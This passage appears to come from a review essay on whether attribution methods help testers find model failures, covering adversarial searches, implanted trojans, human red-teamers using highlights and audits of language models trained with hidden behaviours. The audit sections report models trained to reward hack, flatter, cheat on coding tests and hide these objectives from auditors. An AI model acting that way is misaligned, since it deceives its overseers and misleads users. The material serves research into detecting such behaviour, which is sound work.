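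Averaged over the six solvers, the rates for the top node were within two percentage points of one another for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. But the methods scored the inputs differently. On the attention-based solvers, the plain gradient gave about 60% of its total score to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients gave more than 40% to delivery times.

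Afifi concludes that the methods are equally faithful but give different explanations. The test may be too coarse to separate them, because it alters a whole customer, and two methods can identify the same customer as important but point to different facts about that customer. It's also possible that altering almost any customer changes many decisions. Afifi didn't alter customers at random, so we can't tell how much of the 50% comes from the ranking.

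The control Afifi did run used solvers with random weights:

| Type of solver | Decisions changed, trained | Decisions changed, random weights | Drop in log-probability, trained | Drop in log-probability, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph network with experts | 47% | 14% | 7.28 | −0.40 |

Afifi takes the 27% as a sign that part of the attention solver's saliency comes from its architecture and not from training. That may be right, but the last column suggests another explanation. In the untrained attention solver, altering the top customer barely changed the probability of the original choice. If an untrained solver gives customers nearly equal probabilities, a tiny disturbance can change its decision whichever customer is altered. A better control for guided search would use the untrained copy's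 ranking to test the trained solver. If that worked nearly as well as the trained solver's own ranking, the benefit would have to come from the architecture or the data.

Afifi also ran a small guided search of the kind this question is about. Let $\Delta$ be the solver's margin between its choice and the best alternative. For each permitted relaxation $c$, such as a later delivery deadline or a larger vehicle, the gradient gives an estimate of the change needed to close the margin:

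$$\delta_c=\frac{\Delta}{\left|\partial\Delta/\partial x_c\right|}$$

The search tries the three smallest relaxations and checks each by rerunning the step. It changed the decision, or made an impossible choice possible, in 32% to 49% of steps. That is a good success rate for three queries, but without a comparison to a search that tries three relaxations at random, we can't tell what the gradient added.

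### When faithfulness means vulnerability to attack

Hsieh and colleagues judge attributions by the same measure they use to define a good one. They assume that small adversarial changes to relevant features should easily alter the prediction, and that changes to irrelevant features should not. If faithful scores are defined as the ones that pick out easily attacked features, the claim that guided search works because its scores are faithful means only that an attack goes well when it starts with the features that are easiest to attack, which is true by definition.

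The definition is defensible. Every deletion test needs a filler for what it removes, and the filler can decide the result, as SHAP's scores on MNIST show. A small adversarial change needs no filler and stays close to the original input. It also captures the influence of absent features, which deletion misses. For example, a classifier may label a digit a 7 partly because certain pixels are black, and would label it a 9 if they were white. Hsieh and colleagues count such absences as part of the reason for the prediction, which seems right if the question is why the classifier labelled the digit a 7 rather than a 9.

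The objection to the adversarial definition is that a model can be easy to break by changing a feature that had almost nothing to do with its answer. In the invented film review, the definition might rank "ending" first for this reason. The definition is a sound measure of vulnerability, but calling it faithfulness hides the difference between the features the model used and the features that make it easy to break.

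Hsieh and colleagues also built an attribution method, Greedy-AS, from attacks. It estimates $\epsilon^*_S$ for thousands of random sets of pixels, fits a regression to find which pixels matter most, adds the best ones to the ranking and repeats. As expected, it does best on the measure it optimises, but its gain on ImageNet was surprisingly small. It scored 44.0 against the plain gradient's 45.5 (lower is better), a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It took 136 seconds per image, and the gradient took 0.024. An attacker who had already run the thousands of attacks Greedy-AS needs would have little use for its ranking.

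Some newer attribution methods are also searches, but for evidence rather than small adversarial changes. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into regions and queries the model repeatedly to find an order in which adding regions restores its answer quickly and removing them destroys it. In greedy versions of this search, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of regions, while in PhaseWin it grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions. PhaseWin does very well on insertion and deletion, which are close to what it optimises. Using such a ranking to guide an attack would mostly show that one search can help another, as with deletion scores.

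Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use adversarial examples in a different way. They first attack a BERT classifier, then compare its explanation for the original text with its explanation for the altered one. Their argument is that the model must have reasoned differently to reach a different label, so a faithful explanation should change. The score is

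$$d=\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a rank correlation like Kendall's. A score of 0 means the same order, 0.5 unrelated orders and 1 a complete reversal. On film reviews with a word-swapping attack, LIME scored 0.74, SHAP 0.71, integrated gradients 0.53 and the plain gradient 0.17. The order differs from the one on comprehensiveness, where the plain gradient (0.36) beat integrated gradients (0.19).

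The plain gradient's failure is less damning than it looks, because part of this result probably comes from signs. With two labels, evidence for "positive" is equally evidence against "negative". When an attack flips the label, a method with signed scores will tend to reverse its ranking of the words even if the model treats every word as before, while a method that reports only the size of the gradient will hardly change. This effect should be weaker with more than two labels. On AG News, which has four, LIME fell to 0.64 and SHAP to 0.62, and the plain gradient rose to 0.23. Random scores would average 0.5 and beat the plain gradient everywhere. Manna and Sett present the test as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so a random explanation may pass it without contradiction.

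To avoid circularity, Manna and Sett didn't use gradient-based attacks, which draw on the same information as gradient explanations. Their word-swapping attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them. LIME and SHAP also work by removing words, so this choice may favour them, although Manna and Sett reply that modern explanation methods don't use such simple rankings.

Attack success can be independent evidence for faithfulness only if the faithfulness test differs from the attack in both the changes it permits and the information it uses. The trigger tests of He and colleagues come closest for text, since they don't need an attack or a filler. A tester could score several attribution methods on those tests, then run the same word-substitution search with each method's word ranking and with a random order. None of these experiments has made that comparison.

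## Implanted faults and human testers

The word and pixel searches described so far start from an input the tester already has, and attribution scores only help choose what to change in it. Testers also hope attributions will lead them to faults they didn't know to look for, such as an X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital's tag instead of the bones. Researchers can test this by implanting a fault in a model and checking whether an attribution method points to it. They can also give attributions to people trying to break a model and measure whether they succeed faster.

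### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

A trojan is a fault deliberately trained into a network so that a particular feature of the input (the trigger) produces an unexpected output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned the network after altering or relabelling a few of every several thousand training images. Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects. For example, the network classified a photograph as an albatross if a picture of a clownfish was pasted anywhere in it, and as a cicada if it happened to contain a fork. The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of images, and the ordinary objects worked on 31% to 43%.

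Casper and colleagues made the test for attribution methods easy by using only the patch trojans and giving each of 16 methods images that already contained the trigger. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the attribution map and the true position of the patch, over 100 images on each of two networks. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network.

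Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and sampled Shapley values did slightly better on average. All of these methods except the plain gradient work by running the model on altered images, so the best methods were mostly those that resemble a search.

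Correlation is a harsh measure of whether a map would help a person. The patches were 64 pixels square in images 224 pixels square, so each covered a share $p\approx0.08$ of the image. If a map marks a fraction $k$ of the patch's pixels and nothing else, its correlation with the true position is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{k(1-p)}{1-kp}}$$

With $k=0.1$, this is only 0.30, although such a map would lead a tester straight to the patch. The comparison with the edge detector is therefore more informative than the raw scores, but it may also underrate methods that mark a few pixels precisely.

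Casper and colleagues also tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which need no image containing the trigger. These methods build a new image, or a patch to paste into one, that pushes the network towards a chosen output. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose correctly 49% of the time with the best single method, and no method worked for the style trojans. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, but the margin was not statistically significant.

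Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods achieve more than attribution methods while being given less. That seems fair, since the synthesis methods had to produce the trigger and the attribution methods only had to mark it. But the study did not test the two kinds of method in the same way, because no people saw the attribution maps. Choosing from eight options is also easier than real testing, where testers have no list containing the answer. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

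### Triggers missing from the data

Suppose a trojaned network behaves exactly like a clean one until its trigger, such as a fork, appears in the image. If the trigger is in neither the input nor any altered version that the attribution method tries, both networks produce the same outputs and gradients, and therefore the same attribution scores. The attribution map would correctly explain why the network gave its answer for that image, but it would not show the fork because the image didn't contain one. A more faithful method would therefore not help find the trojan.

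A tester who has images with the trigger may not need an attribution map. Casper and colleagues point out that looking at how the network handles the data can work just as well. For example, if the network labels photographs of forks "cicada", they would appear in a list of its mistakes.

A rare trigger is easy to miss even when the data contains it. A tester who inspects 50 maps has about a 39% chance of seeing a feature that occurs in 1% of images, and less than a 2% chance if it occurs in one image in 3,000. Pooling maps over a whole dataset helps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions, such as sky or road, and records the average saliency of each. The resulting tables revealed shortcuts (features that predict the label in the training data but not in general) even when only a small fraction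 of the images contained them. An older approach, which *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) traces to work from 2019, is to cluster the maps and have a person inspect the clusters. Both methods can reveal a fault nobody had guessed, provided it occurs in the data.

Unlike the perfect switch in the argument above, a real network that learns a shortcut can also change how it treats images without it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on cats and automobiles, with a small white square in the top-left corner of every automobile picture. On test images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and the plain saliency map did so 56% of the time. A tester who noticed this repeated focus on an empty corner would have a good clue, but only because the square was always in the same place.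 Casper and colleagues put their patches in random positions, so their network had no fixed location to associate with the patch.

Gradients can also help find an absent trigger if the tester doesn't tie them to the pixels of an existing image. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest to find four further trojans in the same network, whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these entries trained an image generator to produce patches that fooled the network. The other, TextCAVs, turned words into directions $v_c$ in the network's internal activations $h$ and measured how fast the score for class $k$ rises in each direction:

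$$S_c=\nabla_h f_k(h)\cdot v_c$$

It then ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean network. This uses the same kind of derivative as a saliency map, but the candidates come from a vocabulary instead of one image. The method needs a clean network for comparison, which a tester may not have. Style trojans remained hard for everyone. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that another entry, FEUD, had trouble with every trigger except patches, and the most trouble with styles.

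### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied shortcuts that a tester has no reason to suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In the faulty versions, one class of training images carried an added signal, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a signal, they added it to clean images from other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the linked class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal.

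They then compared maps from the faulty and normal networks. When the X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps highlighted it. For bone age, the similarity between these maps and an ideal map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four attribution methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. For background blur it was only 0.13 to 0.21. Maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, also partly matched a map that marks only the tag, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. This fits the edge-detector result, since a tag is a conspicuous object with sharp outlines whether or not the network uses it.

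Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, then judged dog-breed classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
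|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who saw concept scores rejected it when warned. These scores measure how much a class depends on a concept that the user names, so someone first has to think of testing for the signal.

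The saliency maps were still of some use. People who saw them rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, with or without a warning, while people who saw only predictions never rated it lower. But a neutral rating of 3 falls far short of identifying the fault. Adebayo and colleagues advise using attributions to confirm a suspicion, on images that contain the suspected signal and for the class it is linked to. Even then, adding the signal to clean images and rerunning the model is a more direct test, which they used themselves to decide which networks were faulty.

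Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965, while an ideal explanation scored 1. They instead trained a separate classifier to predict from a single map whether it came from a faulty network. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks, used maps from 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on maps from the rest. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the maps contained no usable information.

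On simple pictures of coloured 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time using maps from integrated gradients, even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to a class unconnected with it. On flat shapes, its accuracy for such images was 59% to 69%. People usually can't see these differences in the maps.

So the maps do contain traces of a fault that the image doesn't show. But the classifier learned to detect them from 140 networks that Cardozo and colleagues had labelled as faulty or normal, all for one known artefact. Someone looking for an unknown fault in a single model has no such labelled examples. The images were also far simpler than X-rays or photographs.

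### People writing hard inputs

People can also use attributions to attack a model, drawing on their own knowledge to decide what to change. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to write quiz questions that people could answer and computers couldn't. As the enthusiasts typed, the interface showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that mattered most to its answer. The question writers attacked a search engine that matches words against earlier questions, and a recurrent neural network whose highlights came from gradient times input.

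The 115 question writers produced 1,213 questions. The first-round questions targeted only the search engine, but a neural network's accuracy on them fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. Human players answered 89.7% of a sample correctly, compared with 84.2% of ordinary questions, so the new questions weren't simply harder.

In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the search engine's highlights in a question about conic sections fell on "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer replaced the phrase containing them with a formula, and the model wrongly answered "sphere". In another example, a writer attacking the neural network repeatedly edited the highlighted words but gave up without fooling it. The search engine's highlights come directly from the word matches it uses to find an answer, so they should be much more faithful than a gradient score for a neural network. The examples fit the view that more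 faithful scores guide writers better, but they are too few to establish it, and the search engine may simply have been easier to fool.

All the question writers saw the highlights, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without them. They also saw the model's guesses change as they typed, which would let anyone improve a question by trial and error. In interviews, several writers said they found it most useful to learn which clues the model recognised as stock clues.

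Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, compared contractors working with and without a tool. Their classifier had to catch any story continuation in which a character gets hurt, and the contractors tried to write injuries that it would miss. The tool highlighted each token according to its gradient norm. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each one lowered the classifier's score.

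| Classifier | Minutes per failure, without the tool | Minutes per failure, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (95% interval 16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool cut testers' time by about 35% on the first classifier and 41% on the second. But Ziegler and colleagues tested the highlighting and the replacement list only together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the highlighting alone helped. They leave comparing the two to future work.

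The highlighting corresponds to the importance ranking in an automatic word attack, and the replacement list corresponds to the testing of substitutes. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, testing substitutes accounted for nearly all of the gain. If the same is true for people, most of the time the contractors saved came from the replacement list. But a ranking may help people more than it helps a program, because people can't try every word in a passage in a few seconds.

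The testers' skill also mattered. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because they followed different rules of thumb.

### Highlights on their own

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to isolating the effect of the highlights. Participants were given hotel reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled genuine or fake. They had three minutes to edit each review so that the label changed, without altering the experience it described. Everyone could see the model's confidence change after each edit, so the groups, of about 25 people each, differed only in the explanations they saw. After every two reviews with explanations, participants edited one without.

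| Explanation shown | Labels flipped with the explanation | Labels flipped without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights, plus a list of 40 cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were on the screen, but LIME didn't, even though people used LIME's highlights. Their first word replacement fell on the top fifth of LIME's words 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. So giving people somewhere to start wasn't enough to help them, and the benefit of integrated gradients probably came from which words it highlighted.

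The most useful highlights came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's labels on 13,700 other reviews, not from attributions of BERT's own predictions. The linear model agreed with BERT 88% of the time. Because it gives a word the same weight in every review, it can't faithfully explain how BERT handled a particular review, but it does summarise BERT's general tendencies. Li and Yang's automatic attack used similar information when it ranked words by their record in earlier attacks. Arora and colleagues didn't test a linear model trained on the true labels. It might have worked as well, in which case the benefit would come from information about fake reviews rather than about BERT.

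One result strongly supports faithfulness, though it comes from the easiest case for attributions. Arora and colleagues also had people attack a linear classifier, whose word weights explain its predictions exactly. Seeing the weights raised the share of labels people flipped from 8.2% to 36.7%.

### What an imperfect map is worth

Defenders of attributions can reply that a map needn't be accurate to save people time. Suppose a tester needs $T$ minutes to find a failure unaided, and checking the place a map suggests takes $c$ minutes. If the suggestion is right with probability $h$, and the tester starts from scratch when it's wrong, the expected time is

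$$c+(1-h)\,T$$

This average is less than $T$ whenever $h>c/T$. With $T=20$ and $c=1$, the map saves time if it's right in more than 5% of cases. If it's right in 40% of cases, the average falls to 13 minutes, as large a saving as Ziegler and colleagues measured for their whole tool.

The argument holds only if the tester can quickly recognise a wrong suggestion. Someone editing text with the model's score on the screen can do this in seconds. Participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues had to judge a model from its predictions and explanations, so a misleading map could make them doubt a sound model or trust a faulty one. This difference may explain why attributions look better in the editing experiments than in the search for unknown shortcuts.

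The saving might also have nothing to do with the map's accuracy. Highlights may make people work more systematically or give up less easily. Medical trials deal with the same problem by giving some patients a sham treatment, and *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) argues for doing the same when testing AI tools. A placebo map would have as many highlighted words as a real one and the same range of colours, but would contain no information about why the model gave its answer. Researchers could make one by shuffling the scores within each text, or by computing it on a copy of the network with random weights.

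Some studies have used such controls, but for other tasks. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help, and some saw random saliency maps or maps from a deliberately flawed model. Arora and colleagues report that none of the study's explanations affected people's trust in the model. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people tried to predict a model's answers. They did worse with maps unrelated to the model than with no maps, so the real maps had some value. But the review found that maps of where people look, which contain no information about the model, usually helped more than saliency maps. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), control conditions did as well as the best saliency maps.

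*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tests written explanations instead of maps. People estimated how large a model's error was, and some read an explanation from a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and these differences were well within chance. Both kinds of explanation raised people's confidence slightly. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites older psychological research in which people were often content with an explanation that told them nothing. Testers' opinions of a map are therefore poor evidence that it helps, so it's better to count the failures they find.

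None of these placebo experiments had people search for a model's failures, but Ziegler and colleagues' set-up would work well for one that did. Every contractor would keep the replacement list. Some would see no highlights, and others would see highlights that were shuffled, taken from another model, or produced by the classifier itself. If shuffled highlights saved as much time as the classifier's own, the time saved would not depend on their accuracy. If another model's highlights saved as much, the benefit would come from general knowledge about injuries in stories.

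The experiment would be affordable. Suppose contractors took 16 minutes per failure with shuffled highlights and 13 with real ones. If they find failures at random at a constant average rate, and differ little from one another, each group would need about 360 failures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 175 hours of work in total.

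## Language models: token scores and audits with interpretability tools

A classifier gives one label for each input, so it is usually clear what an attribution explains. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a response of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=P(y_1\mid x)\,P(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots P(y_n\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

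A tester who wants to know which words of the prompt to change must first decide which part of this product to explain.

### Which output, and against which alternative

Nguyen illustrates the choice with a translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", so an explanation of how the model chose that token should credit them. An explanation of which part of the prompt accounts for "noir" should credit "black" and give no credit to the model's own words.

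Nguyen measured where attribution goes in OLMoE, a small open model, by applying integrated gradients to its answers to 120 factual questions. The tokens the model had already written received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens that carry no content. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the prompt hardly mattered. For example, a tester who finds a false statement in a summary may see the preceding words of the summary highlighted, although a sentence in the source document led to the mistake.

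Giving credit only to the prompt also changes how the prompt's tokens rank. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared an average of 56% of their top five tokens. A search that changes five tokens would therefore start with about two different tokens depending on which ranking it used.

The ranking also depends on how the tester measures the output. A model gives each possible next token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradients are related by

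$$\nabla\log p_y=\nabla z_y-\sum_v p_v\nabla z_v,\qquad\nabla p_y=p_y\,\nabla\log p_y$$

A change that raises every logit equally has no effect on the output, but it still counts in an attribution of the logit. Nguyen found a correlation of 0.57 between the token rankings for the logit and the log-probability, and 0.47 between those for the log-probability and the probability. At any single point, the gradients of the log-probability and the probability differ only by the factor $p_y$, so they rank the tokens identically. But integrated gradients average over a path along which $p_y$ changes, so the two rankings can differ.

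For a tester, the most useful target is often the difference in log probability between the model's answer $a$ and a particular wrong answer $b$, which is $\log p_a-\log p_b=z_a-z_b$. In the prompt "The capital of France is", we expect "capital" to matter most for choosing "Paris" over "Lyon", and "France" for choosing "Paris" over "Rome". Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig (2022), who found that naming the alternative changes the attributions and makes them easier to interpret.

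Many failures involve a whole passage rather than one token. A tester can add up the log-probabilities of the passage's tokens, but the total measures only how likely the model is to produce that exact wording. If an edit to the prompt leads the model to make the same false claim in other words, the total falls even though the failure remains. Nguyen points out that scoring the original response again doesn't test the same thing as generating a new one. Testers who are searching for failures need to generate the new response.

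### What counts as removing a token

Deleting a token can leave a prompt that no user would write, and Lee and colleagues warn that unnatural inputs can make explanations unfaithful. Still, methods that alter tokens have identified some tokens that triggered prompt poisoning or biased answers.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep the token's position and average over everything that could fill it. For a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

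$$A_\mu=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v P(r\mid p_{\mu\to v})\,B(v)}$$

where $p_{\mu\to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ in that position and $B(v)$ is how likely the model considers $v$ there, given the rest of the prompt.

The sum includes the original token, so the score can't exceed $-\log B(p_\mu)$. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 98% certain, its score is at most 0.02, however much another token would change the response. That is reasonable for measuring how much information the token added. But an attacker can put an unlikely token there, and the score is almost no help in predicting the effect.

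Shilpika and colleagues also replaced each token with its most likely alternatives and ran the models again. Replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores tended to produce more varied responses. The score therefore seems to predict the effect of plausible swaps, at least on the seven prompts and eight models tested, where every model had under 2 billion parameters. However, computing the score exactly means running the model with every vocabulary token in every position. For GPT-2, one of the models tested, the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt needs about a million runs, which already include every single-token swap a tester could try.

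A tester still has to generate a new response, as one example shows. A small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe in a prompt that began with "Passage". The "age" in that word had a negative score, so the garbled answer would have been more likely, on average, with other text there. Replacing "age" with the model's preferred "entence" produced the nonsense word "Passentence" and a coherent answer. The score identified a useful place to edit, but it couldn't predict the new answer because it measured only the old answer's probability.

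### Faithfulness tests on generated text

Token attributions pass some faithfulness tests on generative models. Nguyen compared the ranking from integrated gradients with five random orders, changing 12 positions. The ranking did better on 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and on 78% under insertion. These figures cover one method on short answers. They don't measure how much better the ranking did or whether replacing the top tokens would produce a wrong answer.

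The same attributions were far from adding up to the change in output. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and gradients don't capture the resulting jumps in output. For example, if a function rises steadily by 1 and also jumps by 1, it changes by 2, but its slopes account for only half of that. In OLMoE, the median discrepancy was 121% of the change in output with 50 steps along the path and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced it to 17% with 200 steps.

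The size of this discrepancy was only weakly correlated with how well the ranking did on deletion (−0.26) and insertion (−0.22). A tester who needs only a ranking can therefore tolerate scores that don't sum to the right total. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover integrated gradients here, because they aren't complete on this model.

Testers often can't compute gradients, because many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the response. After training, the network needs no more queries to the model. The paper describes these attributions as observational, not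 causal, so a tester would still have to change the prompt sentence and check whether the response changes.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

A tester who has the gradients can use the HotFlip formula to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, but the estimate is no more exact for a generative model than for a classifier. The vocabulary is also large, so a search picks the best of tens of thousands of estimates, and the one it picks tends to overstate the effect.

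A calculation shows why searches test candidates on the model instead of trusting the estimate. Suppose the true effects of 10,000 possible swaps follow a bell curve. The table gives the expected true effect of the chosen swap in standard deviations.

| Correlation between estimated and true effects | Take the best estimate | Test the 100 best estimates and keep the best swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
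| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Testing all 10,000 swaps would give 3.9. With a correlation of 0.3, most of the benefit comes from testing, since even 100 random candidates give 2.5. But the weak gradient still helps, because a random search would have to test nearly 900 candidates to reach 3.2. The correlations are assumptions, and the true figure will vary with the model, the prompt and the position.

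### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Testers of language models also look for unknown tendencies, such as a bias that appears only on certain topics. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which they train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask investigators to find it. This resembles planting trojans in image classifiers, but the behaviour is usually a tendency rather than a response to one fixed trigger.

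Some of the tools in these audits read or change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, and others only help the investigator prompt the model. Most don't score the words of a prompt, so the results are evidence about whether looking inside a model helps testers, not about whether input attributions are faithful.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in ways its designers didn't intend. They had also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to compare tools, since even the overall success rate has a 95% interval from 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the audit once they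 know the answer.

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that the audit can be repeated. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours each, including flattery, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations. Some copies learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger one, KTO, penalises confessions as well as rewarding concealment. Combining the behaviours, training sources and concealment methods gave $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

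The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most versions, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 set-ups. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
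| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a plain document. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer whose first words are already written. None of these methods needs access to the model's internals. They helped only when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them.

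### What internal access added

Five of the tools used activations. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that people can often label, such as "AI governance". The logit lens shows which words are already likely at an intermediate layer. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two were forms of steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess.

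The effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Among models with the weaker protection against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but success stayed near 34% on those trained on conversations. With KTO, the stronger protection, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 on the conversation models. The average effect across all four kinds of model is close to zero, largely because honesty steering lowered success by 13 points. The other four tools raised it by roughly 3 points on average.

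Text completion with generated prompts had a far larger effect, but almost entirely on the document models. On those models, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs with the weaker protection and 82.6% with KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The document models had learned texts describing the behaviour, so asking them to continue a document could probably reproduce the description. In those cases the tool worked much like a search of the training data. On the hardest models, trained on conversations and protected with KTO, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

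Internal tools helped in some individual cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised that to 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14. Prefilling and text completion, with generated prompts, each reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but user sampling with generated prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 on the conversation version. The model wrote messages as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different companies.

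The features about regulation were useful because they suggested a topic, and the agent then confirmed the bias by asking questions. The features didn't need to explain the bias for this to work. A tester can use an imperfect saliency map in a similar way.

### When good evidence doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could reveal relevant evidence without improving the audit. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent also mistook another model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy, even though Petri's conversation summaries plainly described the enthusiasm.

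A tool can also distract the agent from things it would otherwise have found. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that had only chat. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time on these false leads.

None of the 13 set-ups tests whether the agent benefits from accurate information about the model it is auditing. A placebo could test this, as it could with human testers. The agent would receive features or descriptions taken from the original Llama, or from a model with a different hidden behaviour. If it still did better than with chat alone, the gain would come from having more topics to ask about. The 56 models are public, so other researchers could run this control.

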